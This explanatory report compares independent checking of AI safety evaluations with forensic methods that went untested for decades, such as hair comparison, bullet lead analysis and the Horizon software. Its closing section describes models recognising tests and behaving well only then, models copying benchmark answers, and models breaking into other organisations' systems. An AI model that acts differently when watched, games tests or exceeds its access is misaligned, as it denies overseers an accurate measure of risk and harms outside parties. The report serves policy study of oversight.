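AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of IVOs that developers hire. An insurer that misses a danger has to pay the claim, whereas an auditor may lose some reputation, so insurers would have a stronger financial reason to find out whether a safety test predicts real harm. They may also invest in safety that their customers neglect. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. When one house becomes safer, the insurer gains because the neighbours' houses are also less likely to burn.

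Fire insurers have long records of past fires, but AI insurers don't yet have good data on how often losses occur or how large they are. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. It suggests a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data, and government support for catastrophic losses too large for the private market.

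Insurance works worst for the biggest losses. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Insurance seems better suited to common, moderate harms, for which insurers would gradually learn which tests to trust.

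Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another liability scheme, in which developers share the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. Each company would then have a reason to monitor its rivals, and rivals have the expertise to do it well. But after an accident, every developer would also have a reason to deny that AI had caused it.

### Secrecy and cost

Developers worry that evaluators who have worked inside one company could carry its methods to the next. This worry is reasonable because so few people are qualified to do the work. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having staff watch could stop employees from speaking freely. The bar on simultaneous work seems fair, although it would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

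Details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to a competitor and essential to judging the model's risk. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators see such material in secure settings under confidentiality agreements, and give an independent arbitrator the final say when a company objects. They would also let an evaluator report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could keep its secret but would not pass the evaluation by refusing to share it.

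Better checking will cost more. The new audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice what plants had been paying. Kalkar and colleagues propose varying the fee with the amount of work, so that smaller companies would pay less. For the largest developers, the delay may matter more than the fee. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, and the follow-up assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 would take about eight weeks.

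## What the cases share and where they differ

AI developers worry that an outside assessment might delay a release by weeks. In the cases below, people relied on a method for two years to most of a century before anyone publicly exposed a serious weakness in it. The last column gives the approximate time from the method's first use to that exposure.

| Case | Who devised or ran it | Who held the data | Who could challenge it | What exposed the weakness | How long it took |
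|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet lead | The FBI | The FBI | Defence lawyers, with no outside examiners to call | Smelters' records, then a scientific review | Nearly 40 years |
| Firearms comparison | Firearms examiners | Examiners and researchers, who publish studies | Defence lawyers, with outside experts from about 2019 | Scientific reviews in 2009 and 2016 | Most of a century |
| DNA mixture software | Companies and government laboratories | The developers | Defence lawyers, if they could get access | A defence expert's reading of New York's code | Up to 6 years for New York's program |
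| 911 call analysis | A police officer | The same officer | Defence lawyers, if they learned of it | Other researchers' studies of new calls | About 15 years |
| Cannabis tests in Chicago | A university laboratory | The laboratory | Drivers who could pay for an expert | A pooled hearing (urine); the laboratory's own check, disclosed late (blood) | 7 to 8 years |
| Horizon | Fujitsu | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Subpostmasters, alone until 555 sued together | Error logs that the lawsuit brought out | 20 years |
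| 737 MAX | Boeing, using FAA guidance | Boeing | The FAA | Two crashes | About 2 years |
| AI evaluations | AI developers | AI developers | Anyone for released models, invited evaluators for others | Audits of benchmarks; break-ins during tests | About 2 years for one coding benchmark |

Each of these cases became known because something went wrong or somebody complained. Nobody investigates an untested method that happens to work, so the cases are not a representative sample. They can suggest why flaws persist, but not how often untested methods are flawed.

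### Four conditions and their exceptions

In most of the cases, the people who relied on the method also controlled the data needed to check it. Firearms comparison is the clearest exception, because any researcher with some guns and willing examiners can run a trial. That may be why it has large published studies and bullet lead analysis never had them. In two other cases, control was weaker than it looked. Tobin and Randich tested the FBI's assumptions with smelters' records, and psychologists tested Harpster's signs of guilt on calls they had collected themselves.

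Most of the people who could have challenged a method couldn't afford to. In the Horizon case, that changed when a litigation funder backed the 555 claimants. The MAX had no opponent at all. Even with funding, a method may go unchecked. Pickett's lawyers won their appeal over TrueAllele's source code, but there is no public record that anyone then read it.

Judges often treated other judges' acceptance of a method as proof that it worked. Giannelli found in 2018 that no reported American case had ever rejected bitemark testimony, although it did worst of all the methods in PCAST's review. He cites the explanation of Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, that a busy trial judge can refuse a hearing by citing decades of rulings and can expect the appeals court to uphold the refusal. The exception is 911 call analysis, because a judge rejected it early and its supporters then tried to keep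 it away from judges.

The testers usually had little to lose from a mistake. The FBI lost nothing from a false match, and the Post Office could collect money from a false shortfall. Boeing had a great deal to lose from a crash but still left its assumption about pilots largely untested, probably because it believed the assumption. A heavy penalty gives a company a reason to guard against dangers it knows about, but may not prompt it to look for others.

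### A shortage of opponents or a shortage of science

These methods may have gone unvalidated because nobody with money and a motive opposed them. Another possible explanation is that no independent scientist had studied them, so an opponent would have had no independent research to cite. Paying for defence experts would help with a shortage of opponents, but the experts would still need that research.

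A shortage of opposing parties explains Horizon well. Computer scientists already knew how to look for faults in accounting software, and the claimants' expert found many once he had the logs. Likewise, Illinois prosecutors dropped ten urine-test cases once the drivers had a leading toxicologist on their side.

In the bullet-lead cases, the lack of scientific research mattered more than the lack of an opponent. Judel Noel challenged the FBI's testimony before Tobin and Randich had published their research and lost, while Michael Behn won a later challenge to similar testimony from the same expert. But an opponent helped bring about that research, because Behn's sister had sought Tobin out.

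Federal judges apply the same Rule 702 to experts in civil and criminal cases, but according to research that Giannelli cites, after *Daubert* they became stricter with experts in civil cases and largely did not with the prosecution's experts. A separate study of reported criminal cases found that *Daubert* had no effect on how often judges admitted expert testimony. Money is a likely reason for the difference, since a drug company facing a lawsuit can hire excellent scientists to attack the other side's evidence. Judges may also be reluctant to exclude evidence against a defendant they think is guilty.

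### The trials of 137 innocent people

*Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) provides evidence on whether missing science was the only problem. If it was, experts should have testified accurately in fields where the science was sound. Garrett is a law professor, and Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. They read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA tests later cleared, and called testimony invalid if the expert's conclusion misstated the data or had no data to support it.

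Prosecution experts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60 percent. Among the 113 trials in which the forensic evidence pointed to the defendant, the share was about 71 percent (80 trials). The invalid testimony came from 72 experts at 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, so the problem was not limited to a few bad analysts.

Blood typing was the most common kind of evidence, and its science was sound, since researchers knew how many people had each blood type. At Gary Dotson's rape trial in 1979, the analyst told the jury that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had Type B blood, a type shared by 11 percent of white people. The analyst did not mention that the victim was also Type B and that her fluids were mixed into the sample. The testimony implied a likelihood ratio of about 9 (1 ÷ 0.11), but the correct figure was close to 1 because the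 victim's blood type could account for the whole result.

Nobody had such data for hair, so experts made up their own figures. One told a jury that about 5 percent of people had hair the same reddish-yellow hue as Timothy Durham's. Another gave a one in 10,000 chance that someone else shared Chester Bauer's type of head and pubic hair. In a Texas case outside the study, an expert gave odds of one in 15 billion, about three times the number of people then alive, and the appeals court let it stand.

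Garrett and Neufeld found invalid testimony in 57 of the 100 trials with blood typing, but in only 25 of the 65 with hair comparison. Experts misused blood typing even though the science behind it was good. The two rates are not a fair comparison of the fields, because Garrett and Neufeld judged what experts concluded, not whether their methods worked. A hair examiner's testimony could count as valid if it claimed only that two hairs looked similar.

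Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined the experts on the invalid parts of their testimony and called their own experts in only 19 trials. Those experts testified accurately and often pointed out the prosecution's mistakes, but the juries still convicted. Gerald Davis's expert, who earned $100 for his work, said it was an "absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not Davis's. The state's analyst blamed bacteria for the result that excluded Davis, and West Virginia's highest court upheld the conviction.

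Defence experts may still be useful, since the study covers only people whom juries convicted and so leaves out any trial in which an expert persuaded the jury to acquit. The same selection probably inflates the 60 percent, because all the defendants were innocent and any forensic evidence that seemed to incriminate them had to be weak, mistaken or a coincidence. In addition, 93 percent of the cases involved sexual assault, and most of the convictions dated from the 1980s.

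Both researchers had represented some of the people in the study, and the students who checked their work could see how they had classified each trial. The researchers put the transcripts online, so others can repeat the work. They don't claim that invalid testimony caused these convictions, or that they know how common it is in ordinary trials.

### Four countries with different rules

*Admissibility Compared* (Edmond, Cole and colleagues, 2014) examined leading court decisions in the United States, England and Wales, Canada and Australia. Judges in all four places admitted much the same forensic evidence, including from techniques that nobody had shown to be reliable, even though the rules differ and only some require evidence that a method is reliable. England and Australia tend to fund defence lawyers relatively well and are more willing than most American states to pay for defence experts,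 so a lack of money for the defence is probably not the main reason courts admit untested evidence.

This result supports the explanation that there is too little science, because forensic examiners in the four countries use the same techniques and so face the same gaps in the research. But Edmond and colleagues looked at leading decisions rather than everyday trials. A well-funded defence may still win an acquittal by challenging evidence that the judge has admitted, and a survey of admissibility rulings would not include such acquittals.

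The evidence suggests that opponents who have no research to cite usually lose, and that often nobody does the research until someone has a reason to want it. Paying for defence experts would do more good if validation studies were also funded, and vice versa.

### Neutral reviewers and interested opponents

Giannelli would have an independent agency evaluate the research behind forensic methods, because he doubts that courts can do it in criminal cases. PCAST and the National Commission on Forensic Science, on which he served, both wanted NIST to evaluate forensic methods continually. Medicine already has something similar. Eric Lander, later PCAST's co-chair, remarked in 1989 that laboratories had to meet higher standards to diagnose strep throat than to put a defendant on death row. Regulators check medical laboratories even though no opposing party challenges their tests, and a wrong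 result may come to light when a patient stays ill and returns.

A neutral agency could settle a question once, instead of leaving each defence lawyer to raise it again. Its work would also help defendants who plead guilty and never get a hearing. But it may not see the evidence in time, as when the FBI gave its bullet data to the National Research Council's committee too late to be analysed. It may also share the tester's assumptions, as the FAA did about pilots' reaction times. And it needs lasting political support. The national commission that the Justice Department and NIST set up in 2013 ended in 2017.

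Opponents have more reason to look for flaws, but also more reason to exaggerate them. The committee that reviewed bullet lead analysis endorsed only one of the critics' two main findings. In that case and in Horizon, the most convincing answers came after opponents had raised the problem and a neutral party (Mr Justice Fraser, in Horizon) had judged it. This suggests that opponents can choose what to test, while people with no stake in the outcome interpret the results.

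### Hair comparison and the cost of correcting it late

Microscopic hair comparison went wrong on a much larger scale than bullet lead analysis, and a better test exposed the problem. DNA testing showed that some people convicted with the help of hair evidence were innocent. In a hair comparison, an examiner compares the features of two hairs under a microscope, with no standard number of features that must agree. A match would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 if one person in ten had similar hair, and about 10,000 if one in 10,000 did, but nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

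The FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases after three such men were exonerated, according to Global News' *FBI, Justice Department pledge review after flawed hair analysis*. Working with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), they identified nearly 3,000 cases. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports that, as of March 2015, FBI examiners were found to have made erroneous statements in 257 (96 percent) of the 268 trials in which they had testified against the defendant. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of the 28 examiners made such errors.

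At least 35 of those defendants had received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine had already been executed, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. The reviewers counted an error when an examiner had overstated the evidence, which doesn't show that the defendant was innocent. But the review came too late for a court to give those nine people a new trial.

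NACDL reported that the Justice Department had promised not to use time limits or similar procedural objections against prisoners who challenged flawed FBI hair evidence. That promise did not settle what state courts would do. In Hawaii, Daniel Granillo had to wait until July 2026 for a new trial, 36 years after a jury convicted him of kidnapping and sexual assault.

Eddins (2026) describes the trial in the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Granillo v. State of Hawaiʻi*. An FBI agent, Wayne Oakes, testified that a hair from Granillo's car was consistent with the complainant's, and that fibres on her clothes were consistent with the car's seat cover and carpet. The defence asked him how many fibre samples he had and where they came from, but little else. The judge sentenced Granillo to 40 years.

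In October 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors in a letter that the hair testimony had exceeded the limits of the science. The prosecutors told Granillo four months later, and he asked for a new trial in January 2019. The first judge refused because he thought the other evidence was overwhelming. An appeals court refused because the fibres also placed the complainant in the car, and the department had not criticised the fibre testimony in its letter. The Supreme Court pointed out that the National Academies' committee had said in 2009 that fibre comparison has the same limitations as hair comparison.

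The same court had declared in 1997 that the principles behind hair and fibre evidence were "well-established and of proven reliability". Eddins excuses the lawyers at Granillo's trial, saying that in 1990 "no one had reason to question the FBI's methodology". This seems too generous. Garrett and Neufeld cite a 1979 federal appeals court decision that found no foundation for a hair examiner's claim of a one-in-1,000 chance of error. A lawyer in 1990 could have asked Oakes how many other people had similar hair, and Oakes would have had no data to answer with.

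The majority called the expert evidence false. Ginoza (2026), in *Granillo v. State of Hawaiʻi*, agreed that Granillo should have a new trial but wrote separately, partly because an expert could still properly say that the fibres came from the same type of material as his seat covers. This describes the problem more precisely. The fibres may well have come from his car, but the jury did not know how many other cars had the same covers. Neither opinion declared him innocent. If prosecutors try him again, the complainant may have to testify about a night in May 1989, so the delay burdens her too.

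Prisoners elsewhere may not get the same result. The US Supreme Court has never ruled a conviction unconstitutional because scientists later discredited the evidence, according to the Davis Vanguard's summary of a State Court Report essay. Texas passed the first law on such convictions in 2013, and six other states have followed. But in 13 years no Texas prisoner facing execution has won relief under that law.

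### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders can examine a released AI model far more easily than a defence lawyer could examine the FBI's bullet-lead tests. Anyone with an account can try the model, and rival developers have the skill and a commercial reason to look for faults. Companies that rank models also have a reason to look, and one of them, Artificial Analysis, caught models copying answers. This probably helps explain why problems with coding benchmarks became known in a couple of years instead of several decades.

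Outsiders' access largely ends with the released model. Developers use unreleased models inside the company, and they hold the training records and internal reports that might show how those models behave. They control this evidence much as the FBI controls its bullet database.

Repeating a test is also less reassuring with AI. A bullet's composition doesn't depend on who measures it, so a second laboratory could have caught a faulty measurement. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks. It recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.5 percent of their tests. Ten independent teams could all honestly report that figure and understate the true rate by a factor of ten. The Houston examiners who recognised mock cases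 are only a partial parallel, because they were doing the measuring.

The errors that matter most also differ. Critics of forensic science mainly fear a false match, and an innocent prisoner knows the result is wrong and has a strong reason to contest it. In an AI safety test, the worst error is to miss a danger, and there may be no victim to complain until the danger causes harm. The 737 MAX is closer to the AI case, since its passengers could not have known about the untested assumption. Like Boeing, AI developers have a lot to lose from a disaster, so they have a stronger reason to find errors than the FBI had.

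Evaluators do not yet have an equivalent of the DNA tests that revealed the right answers in old hair-comparison cases. Real incidents can show that an assessment was too optimistic, as when Anthropic raised its risk rating after its models broke into other organisations' systems. But a model that has caused no known harm may be safe, or may not yet have encountered the conditions in which it would be dangerous.
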